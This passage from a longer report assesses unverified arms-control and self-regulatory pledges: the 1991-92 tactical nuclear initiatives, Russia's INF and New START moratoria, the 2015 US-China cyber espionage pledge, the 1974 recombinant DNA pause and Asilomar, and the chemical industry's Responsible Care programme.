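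China does have a motive to test. It had carried out only 45 tests by 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so it has more to learn from new ones. SWP argues that, for the same reason, the United States would lose most if everyone resumed testing. American law nevertheless allows the United States to resume if another state tests, and SWP warns that the accusations might provide a legal justification for doing so.

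*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with conventional explosives meant to help the United States recognize muffled nuclear tests. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged the nuclear powers to keep strictly to their moratoria and said that Russia would respond in proportion to any test. He added that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

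## The 1991-92 pledges to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons

In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each promised on television to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. Neither promise was legally binding or subject to inspection. The two countries still took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service over the next decade. Corin calls this the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

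Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. They include artillery shells, land mines, short-range missiles and some aircraft bombs. No treaty has ever limited their number.

### What the presidents promised

President George H. W. Bush said on 27 September 1991 that he would carry out his measures whether or not the Soviet Union followed. Gorbachev answered on 5 October.

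| Weapons | Bush | Gorbachev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground forces | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines |
| Ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest |
| Air defence missiles | No pledge | Move warheads to central storage, destroy some |
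| Air force tactical weapons | Keep | Store them if the United States does the same |
| Long-range forces | Take bombers and some missiles off alert, cancel several new missiles | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert, cancel several new missiles, go 1,000 warheads below the new START limit |

Gorbachev also stopped nuclear testing for a year. On 28 January 1992 Bush added further cuts, ending production of the B-2 bomber and of new warheads for submarine missiles. The next day Boris Yeltsin confirmed Gorbachev's pledges on behalf of Russia and ended production of existing long-range nuclear cruise missiles. He also made some of Gorbachev's vaguer pledges more specific, saying Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical weapons and half of those for air defence and for aircraft.

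The fractions were an improvement on a promise to destroy "some" weapons, which a government can keep by destroying very few. But Russia did not publish how many weapons it had, so outsiders could not calculate how many weapons a third or a half would be.

### Why the pledges had no inspections

Bush was in a hurry because a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev in Crimea in August 1991 and tried to seize power. The coup failed within 72 hours, but Washington could not be sure who had controlled the Soviet arsenal during those days, or who would control it if the country broke up. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* called the thousands of nuclear shells scattered across the western Soviet Union "a potential disaster waiting to happen".

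The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken more than a decade to negotiate. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September and announced them three weeks later. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* reports that he telephoned allied leaders and Gorbachev too late for anyone to discuss the details. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) points out that a president can also take such steps without asking the legislature to approve them.

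Inspections would have been difficult even with more time. The treaties on long-range weapons relied heavily on counting silos, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see. Tactical warheads are small and easy to hide, and the guns, ships and aircraft that deliver them also fire conventional weapons, so inspectors could not have learned much about the number of warheads by counting launchers. They would have had to enter the storage bunkers, where they would also have learned how each side guarded its warheads and probably a good deal about the conventional forces at the same bases.

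### What each side is known to have done

The withdrawals are fairly well established. Corin reports that by July 1992 the United States had removed all its tactical weapons from South Korea and all but some aircraft bombs from Europe. Outside estimates of the number of bombs that remained range from 150 to 500. Russia had brought its tactical weapons home from the other former Soviet republics by the spring of 1992. Other governments had their own reasons to watch the withdrawals. Ukraine halted the shipments for some weeks in March 1992 because it wanted assurance that Russia would destroy the warheads.

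Much less is certain about how many weapons were destroyed. Corin cites estimates by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton University, that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, a cut of 77%. Handler estimated that the Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 21,700 in 1991 and Russia had 3,590 in 2001, a cut of between 76% and 83%. The combined reduction is 16,905 weapons using the lower Soviet figure, close to the 17,000 usually quoted, and 23,605 using the higher one. The two Soviet figures differ by 6,700 weapons, almost as many as the whole American tactical arsenal in 1991.

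Outsiders assembled such figures largely from public statements by American and Russian officials, so the figures are only partly independent of the claims they are used to test. Even the American numbers don't quite match. According to Handler, the United States had pledged to eliminate 850 warheads for its Lance missile, the entire stock. Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by the end of September 1997. The extra 320 may have been warheads retired before the pledge. The discrepancy is harmless, but outsiders needed a disclosure law to find it, and they had no comparable way to obtain Russian documents.

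At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2000, Russia said that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its pledges, but its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, also said that it was still finishing the destruction of warheads from its ground forces. In October 2004 an American assistant secretary of state, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations, and that Russia had carried them out almost completely. Russia would have had little need to argue that the pledges were not obligations if it had kept them.

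The American accusation hardened in 2018, when the Trump administration's review of nuclear policy listed the 1991 initiatives among the commitments Russia was violating. In 2023 Russia said it had moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which it had also supplied with short-range Iskander missiles able to carry them. If Russia has nuclear warheads for those missiles, as it says, they are of a kind Gorbachev promised to eliminate. It is therefore fair to say that the pledges were largely kept in the 1990s, but doubtful that they have been since.

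Inspections today could not settle the older dispute, because inspectors could count the remaining warheads but would have to trust Russian records for how many existed in 1991 and how many Russia dismantled.

### Why both sides cut so deeply

Both governments already wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. A US Joint Staff study had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons could now do most of the same work. The US Navy was interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and NATO members were pressing for withdrawals from Europe. The National Security Archive notes that Gorbachev had made similar proposals years earlier. His new defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, had suggested a ban on tactical nuclear weapons to the US secretary of state earlier that September. Alexei Arbatov,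 a Russian parliamentarian and arms control expert, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons covered by the pledges would have become obsolete and been dismantled anyway.

This explanation is strong but slightly oversimplified. Paul Wolfowitz's policy staff at the Pentagon fought the Joint Staff's recommendation. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reports that Defence Secretary Dick Cheney first offered only to move naval weapons into storage, and that Bush told him to come back with a broader proposal. Bidgood and Revill, citing the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, report that many senior officials in Moscow doubted that Bush's offer was genuine and needed persuading. Obsolete weapons can also stay in storage for decades if nobody has a reason to pay for dismantling them.

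Both sides acted partly to save money. Bush faced a federal deficit of about $200 billion and asked whether the armed forces could save anything. A Soviet official, Vitaly Kataev, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. Kataev's memorandum is dated 16 October, eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, so his figure cannot have prompted the decision, though officials may well have expected savings of that order. The figure also covers the whole package, including the cuts to long-range forces. The Soviet leadership seriously considered abolishing its nuclear bomber force, which would have saved more, but Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, refused.

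The fear of losing control of the warheads best explains the timing. In the earlier model, a shell that mutinous troops or a breakaway republic might seize is a liability, so G, the gain from secretly leaving it in place, is negative. The condition p × L > G then holds even if nobody is watching and p is zero. The danger was smaller than Washington believed, because the Soviet army shared the worry and had already pulled its tactical weapons out of most republics in 1990 and early 1991. Those withdrawals support the explanation, since the Soviet military acted on the danger before anyone had made a promise.

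But the danger gave both sides a reason to move warheads to safe places, and much less reason to destroy them afterwards. A warhead in a guarded Russian depot was no threat to Moscow and might be useful one day, especially as Russia's conventional forces declined. The record fits this quite well, since the withdrawals were quick and visible, while the doubts are about what happened to the warheads in storage.

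Recent treaties had made contact easier. By May 1991 the two countries had finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles under a treaty with inspectors, and in the year before Bush's speech they signed agreements on conventional forces and long-range weapons. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of the speech, and Bush telephoned him later that day. Bush also called Yeltsin, who inherited the pledges three months later. This helps to explain why Moscow answered in eight days, but good relations did not make all Soviet promises reliable. Gorbachev was still denying the biological weapons programme that summer. His military wanted to keep that programme but mostly did not want the nuclear shells.

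### How much the pledges themselves added

Sceptics argue that the two countries would have made the same cuts without any announcement. The United States had already retired several kinds of tactical weapon, including its nuclear demolition charges. According to George Lewis and Andrea Gabbitas of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Bush announced the American cuts mainly to encourage Soviet ones.

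There is good evidence that the pledges at least made the withdrawals faster and broader. Bush's package went further than Scowcroft, his national security adviser, or the military chiefs had recommended, and his commitment to it ended the argument inside the Pentagon. It also gave Gorbachev something to show the officials who distrusted the offer. Without a public exchange, the Soviet Union might still have moved its weapons home, but Yeltsin would have inherited no stated list of cuts, and American officials would have had no specific pledges on which to base their complaints in 2004.

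Gorbachev's October speech also announced a one-year pause in nuclear testing, which Yeltsin extended. Frank von Hippel, a physicist whom Bidgood and Revill cite, traces the American halt to testing partly to this pause. The pause prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill for a matching one, which Bush signed into law in October 1992.

The pledges did little to prevent a later reversal. They did not forbid new types of tactical weapon that the speeches had not mentioned, and either side could drop its pledge without telling the other. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration, which included several officials who had served in 1991, proposed to cut long-range warheads through similar pledges. Russia insisted on a treaty, and the two sides signed a very short one with no verification measures of its own.

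### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

In August 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It accused Russia of deploying one. Russia denied this and said it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first.

NATO governments dismissed the offer of a moratorium on deployment because they believed Russia had already deployed the banned missile. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered mutual inspections to address this complaint, but NATO did not accept.

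On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury suggests that the strike might not have happened if Washington had agreed to a joint moratorium on developing these missiles. That is possible, but Russia was still saying at the time that it was showing restraint, and it must have been developing the missile for years. It had promised only not to deploy such weapons, so it could build one and still claim to have kept its word.

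Russia ended the moratorium openly in August 2025, citing American missile deployments in Europe and Asia. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst writing in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. This is hard to test because neither side had many such missiles ready to deploy in 2019, so some of the delay would have occurred anyway.

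### New START's limits after February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two countries also stopped exchanging data, but Russia promised to stay within the limits. For its last three years, the treaty worked much like an unverified commitment.

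In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Reports differ on whether President Trump rejected the offer or left it unanswered. Trump called the treaty "a poorly negotiated agreement" (Höller, 2026, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*) and wanted a new one that included China, which refused to take part. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

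Russia's position shifted within days. The Straits Times' *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* reports that its foreign ministry first said Russia no longer considered itself bound. Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed observing New START's limits informally for at least six months, but the Kremlin's spokesman said he could hardly imagine an informal extension. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. He added that Washington seemed in no hurry to exceed them, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

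Some analysts quoted in NDTV's *Won't Breach Limits Of Expired Nuclear Treaty If US Does Same* say that Russia wants to avoid an expensive arms race while the war in Ukraine strains its budget. Saving money makes the current pledge easier to keep, as it did in 1991. But the earlier pledges led to the destruction of thousands of weapons, which a change of mind could not undo. The current pledge only requires Russia not to add warheads, and it could start adding them at any time.

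Satellites can count launchers, but they cannot easily show how many warheads each missile carries. Many missiles on both sides carry fewer than they could, so a country at the warhead limit could exceed it by almost 20% by adding one warhead to each of 300 missiles, without building any launchers. American and Russian intelligence may notice the work, but it would be difficult to prove in public.

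Stefanovich judged in March 2026 that Russia still appeared to be observing the limits "to some extent". In August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in proposing anything more. On 11 November, Russia and its military allies expressed regret that nobody had put the Russian proposal into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Their declaration concerned the mutual arrangement Putin had proposed and did not withdraw Russia from the limits, but it is unclear whether Lavrov's promise still holds.

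Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin originally offered to keep the limits for one year, which ends in February 2027.

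## The 2015 US-China pledge on commercial cyber espionage

On 25 September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal business secrets for the benefit of their own firms. The pledge provided for no inspections, and satellites cannot detect hacking. Most of the public evidence about compliance came from cybersecurity companies. It shows that Chinese intrusions fell steeply, but much of the decline came before the pledge. By 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking its promise.

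### What Obama and Xi promised

In 2015, the United States and China pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive edge. The White House published the pledge in its fact sheet on the summit, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same wording in English in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

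The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, to hold high-level talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. Neither gained the right to inspect the other's computers or question its hackers.

China had always denied hacking for commercial gain. When American investigators accused a Chinese army unit of it in 2013, a foreign ministry spokesman called such accusations "both irresponsible and unprofessional". At the summit, Xi said that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). China was therefore promising not to do something it said it did not do. Because it declared no past operations, outsiders had no official baseline for measuring any change.

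Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain either. If that was true, the United States gave up almost nothing, much as Nixon had with biological weapons, and only China would have to change. Obama openly doubted that it would. The Associated Press's *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) reports that he renewed his threat of sanctions on the day of the pledge.

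Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama accepted this. The word "knowingly" in the pledge makes the same allowance. This is reasonable, but it also lets a government deny responsibility for hackers whose work it finds useful.

### Espionage the pledge left alone

The pledge did not cover spying for a government's own purposes. Earlier in 2015, the United States had discovered that hackers had taken the records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. American officials suspected China but treated the theft as ordinary espionage. According to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed grudging admiration for it. The United States also spies on foreign governments and did not want to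 ban the practice.

The pledge also did not cover stealing military technology from a private company for military purposes. It applied only to theft by computer, so it did not cover stealing trade secrets through a human agent either.

The thief's intent separates forbidden theft from permitted theft, so distinguishability is very low. An investigator can often tell which files a hacker copied, but not who in China received them or how the recipients used them. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the main study of Chinese hacking around the time of the pledge, gives navigation technology as an example, because it could serve military, security or economic ends. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group broke into an American technology company and began collecting data on navigation software, but even a complete record of that intrusion would not show whether it broke the pledge.

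The distinction also fits China's economy badly. According to an overview of the debate in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, the Chinese state controls the most important industries, so its leaders separate companies from government less neatly than Americans do. A state-owned manufacturer that builds both airliners and military aircraft could use the same stolen design for both.

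### FireEye's count of intrusions

FireEye, an American company that sold security software and investigated break-ins for customers, studied 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Over nearly three and a half years from early 2013, it found that they had broken into 262 networks, 182 belonging to American organizations and 80 to organizations elsewhere.

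The number of intrusions active at any one time fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. FireEye dates the start of the real decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. A later FireEye article in The Cipher Brief puts the number at just over 30 by early 2015 and around two dozen at the time of the pledge. If the final figure was eight, about 36 of the total fall of 52, or 69%, came before the pledge.

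FireEye's own staff have described the period after the pledge differently. The article in The Cipher Brief describes a decline that levelled off shortly after the summit, and concludes that the pledge "locked in a trend". *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control Treaties* (Porter, 2017), written by FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, describes a steady decline before the pledge and a rapid drop in the theft of American intellectual property after it. A sharp drop after September 2015 would be better evidence that the pledge itself had an effect.

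The count has several weaknesses as a measure of compliance:

- It covers intrusions into public and private organizations for any purpose. It is not a count of commercial thefts.
- The monthly figures are for active intrusions, so one that lasted a year appears in the count many times. Some of the fall could come from victims expelling hackers sooner.
- Victims often discover an intrusion months after it begins. FireEye published in June 2016, so its figures for that spring were probably too low.
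- FireEye saw only what its own products and investigators saw. Porter says that its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, but small suppliers and foreign subsidiaries may have had nobody looking.

FireEye also sold protection against Chinese hackers, which probably makes its finding more credible, since it had little to gain from reporting that there were fewer of them.

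The intrusions continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them. FireEye saw no theft of data in those four cases, but one of the groups had targeted a semiconductor researcher's computer in 2012. The four companies look like the kind of target the pledge was supposed to protect, though semiconductors also have many military uses.

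### Why the intrusions fell

The timing of the American indictments best matches the start of the decline. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. The United States had no prospect of arresting them, but the charges showed that it could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them. Segal cites unnamed officials who said that the indictments had shifted much of the hacking to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. If they were right, some of the apparent decline was only a change in who did the hacking.

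Xi also had domestic reasons to restrain the hackers. Some army hackers were moonlighting for private clients, and some groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones. Xi was running an anti-corruption campaign and bringing cyber operations under central control. The military reorganization explains less than it seems to, because most of the decline in hacking came before 31 December 2015, when the reorganization put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force.

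The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline but may explain the further drop before the summit. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against people and companies involved in serious hacking, and in late August the press reported that his government was preparing to use them against Chinese targets. Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, made a hurried visit to Washington in early September. Sanctions could hurt Chinese companies that benefited from stolen secrets, which made them a more serious L, in the earlier model's terms, than charges against officers who would never stand trial. But FireEye suggests that China may have cut back then simply to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

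The FireEye article in The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that China agreed to give up only operations it no longer wanted. This is hard to reconcile with Meng's visit, because a government that had already lost interest in commercial hacking could have offered the pledge earlier and without rushing.

Another possibility is that the hackers switched to targets in other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. NDTV reports that CrowdStrike, an American competitor of FireEye, made similar observations about targets in Ukraine, India and Mongolia. Such a switch would still be consistent with China's promise to the United States, unless the hackers were stealing from American firms' foreign partners.

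The hackers may instead have become harder to detect. Suppose FireEye detected 60% of intrusions in 2013, so the 60 it saw represented 100. If its detection rate then dropped to 20%, the eight it saw in 2016 would represent 40, and the true fall would be 60% instead of 87%. The rate would have had to drop to 8% for there to have been no fall at all. Porter accepts that FireEye may have missed quieter operations but thinks it almost impossible that the old level of hacking continued without any victim or security company noticing. That seems right, since stealth could plausibly explain part of the decline, but hackers would have had to become enormously better at hiding for it to explain all of it.

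In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) concludes that the pledge sped up the existing decline but was not a watershed. The thesis supplements FireEye's figures with Hackmageddon, a public list of known cyberattacks. This helps check figures drawn from FireEye's own customers, but a public list omits attacks that nobody noticed. The pledge's effect is also hard to separate from that of the sanctions threat, because China made the pledge partly to avoid sanctions. Most likely, the indictments and Xi's campaign began the decline, the sanctions threat deepened it, and the pledge helped keep the level low for a year or two.

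### The accusations of 2018 and the pledge since then

At first, outside observers mostly believed that China was complying. In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). China made similar promises to Britain in October 2015 and to the other G20 members that November. In October 2017 the Trump administration and China reaffirmed the pledge.

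The American position changed five months later. A presidential memorandum printed in the Federal Register (2018) found that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions into, and theft from" the networks of American companies. The memorandum listed both military modernization and economic development among the goals this served, so the finding did not by itself establish a breach of the pledge. But the US Trade Representative's report behind the memorandum claimed that China had violated the agreement. In July, however, the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell, 2018).

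The administration used the trade report's conclusion to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, which is a reason to treat the accusation with caution but not to dismiss it. Stronger evidence came in December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. The hackers had broken into firms that manage other companies' computers and used that access to reach the clients. Britain said the campaign went against China's promises to it and to the G20. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and denied that the government had ever taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

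China probably broke the pledge, at least by the time of the 2018 charges. The range of civilian industries among the victims makes a purely military purpose unlikely. Outsiders still do not know how much of the stolen information reached Chinese companies, or whether hacking ever returned to its 2013 level. Any violation was covert, since China continued to affirm the pledge.

An American trade review in May 2024 again found that Chinese cyber theft had continued. But by then the biggest disputes were over hacking the pledge had never covered, such as Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks to collect intelligence. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They said the company sometimes hacked on orders from China's police and intelligence services, and sometimes on its own initiative and then sold them what it stole. Most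 of the victims named were dissidents, news organizations and government bodies. But if a contractor stole trade secrets on its own initiative, a government that bought them afterward could claim it had not "knowingly" supported the theft.

The pledge has no expiry date, and neither government is known to have renounced it, so it nominally still stood in 2026, but it has little practical force. The regular talks that were supposed to support it appear to have lapsed after the October 2017 meeting, and the two governments do not agree that there was any theft to stop.

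### Private firms as monitors

Security companies gave both governments a public estimate of whether the forbidden activity was rising or falling, which the Biological Weapons Convention never provided. Porter argues that the estimate helped protect the pledge while compliance was good. Without FireEye's figures, a few ambiguous break-ins could have persuaded Americans that nothing had changed. Some were already reaching that conclusion in late 2015. Three weeks after the summit, security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms, and Bill Evanina, a senior American counterintelligence official, said there was "no indication" of any change.

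Private firms can also publish evidence that a government would keep secret to protect its sources. In April 2017, about 20 months before the American charges, PwC and BAE Systems publicly described the campaign against computer service providers. Because several companies track the same groups, they can check one another's work to some extent.

Outside researchers are better at identifying the hackers than many people expected. FireEye never had a single conclusive clue, but it could find patterns because groups reuse tools and servers across many victims and make mistakes, such as leaving language settings in their software. These patterns do not show how closely a group works with the state. The 72 groups FireEye studied included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it doubted that Beijing directed them all to the same degree. In November 2017 American prosecutors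 charged three men from a Chinese security company with hacking Siemens and other firms, and some of the alleged hacking took place after the pledge. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government, although outside researchers had linked the company to the Ministry of State Security.

Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on what the government knew and what the theft was for, the two facts that private firms find hardest to establish. Companies also cannot punish anyone. Porter thinks the private sector's role is to inform governments, which then have to weigh an accusation against everything else they want from the other side. A company's incentives may also change. It chooses what to publish, and it may have customers in the accused country.

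All of this monitoring depends on victims, because theft leaves traces on the networks of companies that have every reason to let investigators in. Treaty inspectors, by contrast, enter the facilities of the party that made the promise. If the pledge had forbidden China to develop hacking tools, the networks of FireEye's customers would have held no evidence of a violation until someone used the tools.

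## Self-regulation by scientists and chemical companies

Governments made most of the promises described so far, but scientists and companies have made unverified commitments too. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of genetic experiment, and they appear to have done so. In the late 1980s American chemical companies promised to keep improving their environmental and safety record. The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but companies that had made the promise did not improve faster than those that had not.

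### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. By 1974 biologists could splice frog DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and grow the plasmid in the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists therefore worried that a dangerous gene might escape from a laboratory and spread.

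Scientists had discussed the danger of combining DNA from different sources for several years. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, lectured at a summer school in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European debate, quotes him recalling about eighty people drinking beer until midnight and arguing about the hazards. Berg gave up his plan to put the tumour virus DNA into bacteria. In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy chose Berg to lead a committee.

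The committee published its letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment:

- Making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that they did not already have.
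- Linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

They asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any harm and that the pause might end some worthwhile research.

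The request covered only a small part of the field and told researchers exactly what not to do. The signatories also followed it themselves. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen decided to sign together. They had developed the plasmid method and were among the people best placed to profit from ignoring the letter.

### Why the pause appears to have held

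Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but breaking it unnoticed would have been hard because many researchers needed plasmids from the few laboratories that had them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some researchers who requested plasmids before the pause were planning the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked". Suppliers could therefore learn what other laboratories intended, at least until those laboratories could make their own materials.

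Publication was probably a stronger safeguard. Academic biologists do experiments largely to publish them, and a paper on a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach. Keeping the result secret would have hidden the breach but removed most of the gain from it (G in the earlier model).

Many scientists protested against the letter but "universally observed" the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Universal compliance is hard to establish because nobody was checking, and an unpublished experiment would have left no public trace. Still, the field was small, and competitors had good reason to expose violations, so the absence of reported violations is better evidence of compliance here than it was for Soviet biological weapons.

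The scientists also gave up little by pausing. They met to reconsider the pause after seven months, and they could do other recombinant DNA work in the meantime. They also shared an interest in restraint. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing the pause with later calls to ban human gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that scientists feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

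### Asilomar and the power of research grants

About 150 scientists from several countries, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The scientists agreed to replace most of the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. The NIH followed the same approach in its guidelines of June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments.

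The NIH made following the guidelines a condition of its grants, though they were not law. Universities had to set up committees to review experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. Few academic biologists could work without federal grants, so the guidelines carried a serious penalty, while the 1974 letter had carried none.

Some researchers broke the rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and *Science* reported the breach that September. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approvals, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. These cases make it less plausible that professional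 conscience alone had been enough in 1974, and they show that the later rules had some force.

A company that spent its own money could ignore the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA without risking a grant. The government asked companies to comply voluntarily. Herbert Boyer had co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, two months before the NIH issued the guidelines. The NIH began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the original fears had been exaggerated, so companies' willingness to accept strict limits for decades was never tested.

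### What Asilomar left out

The organizers kept the deliberate use of the technology as a weapon off the agenda. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) discuss the meeting alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect less than a month later. By then the Soviet leadership had approved a huge secret weapons programme, partly because its advisers saw military uses for genetic engineering. The meeting had only four days and a treaty had just dealt with weapons, which may partly excuse the omission, but the treaty had no inspectors. The pause was hard to break in secret mainly because scientists need to publish their work, and that would not have restrained a weapons laboratory, which has no need to publish.

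Critics also object that the scientists decided a public question among themselves. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the German and American debates, shows that the press was debating genetic engineering, including whether to use it on humans, well before the 1974 letter. The participants at Asilomar narrowed the subject to laboratory safety, their area of expertise. That made agreement easier but left the larger ethical and political questions for later.

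The scientists published their concerns before any accident forced them to, but they may have been too afraid of the public. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents examined it. Early the next year the city let the research proceed with a few extra safeguards.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

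In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. A Canadian trade association had begun planning a programme called Responsible Care in 1984. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in October 1988, according to Debra Phillips, who directed the American version, though other accounts say October 1989.

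Every member of the association had to sign up to the programme, which had ten principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as plant safety, pollution and emergency planning, but set no specific results for companies to achieve. For instance, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices.

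Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a persistent offender but never did. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because competition law limits how far rival companies may punish one another under a joint agreement.

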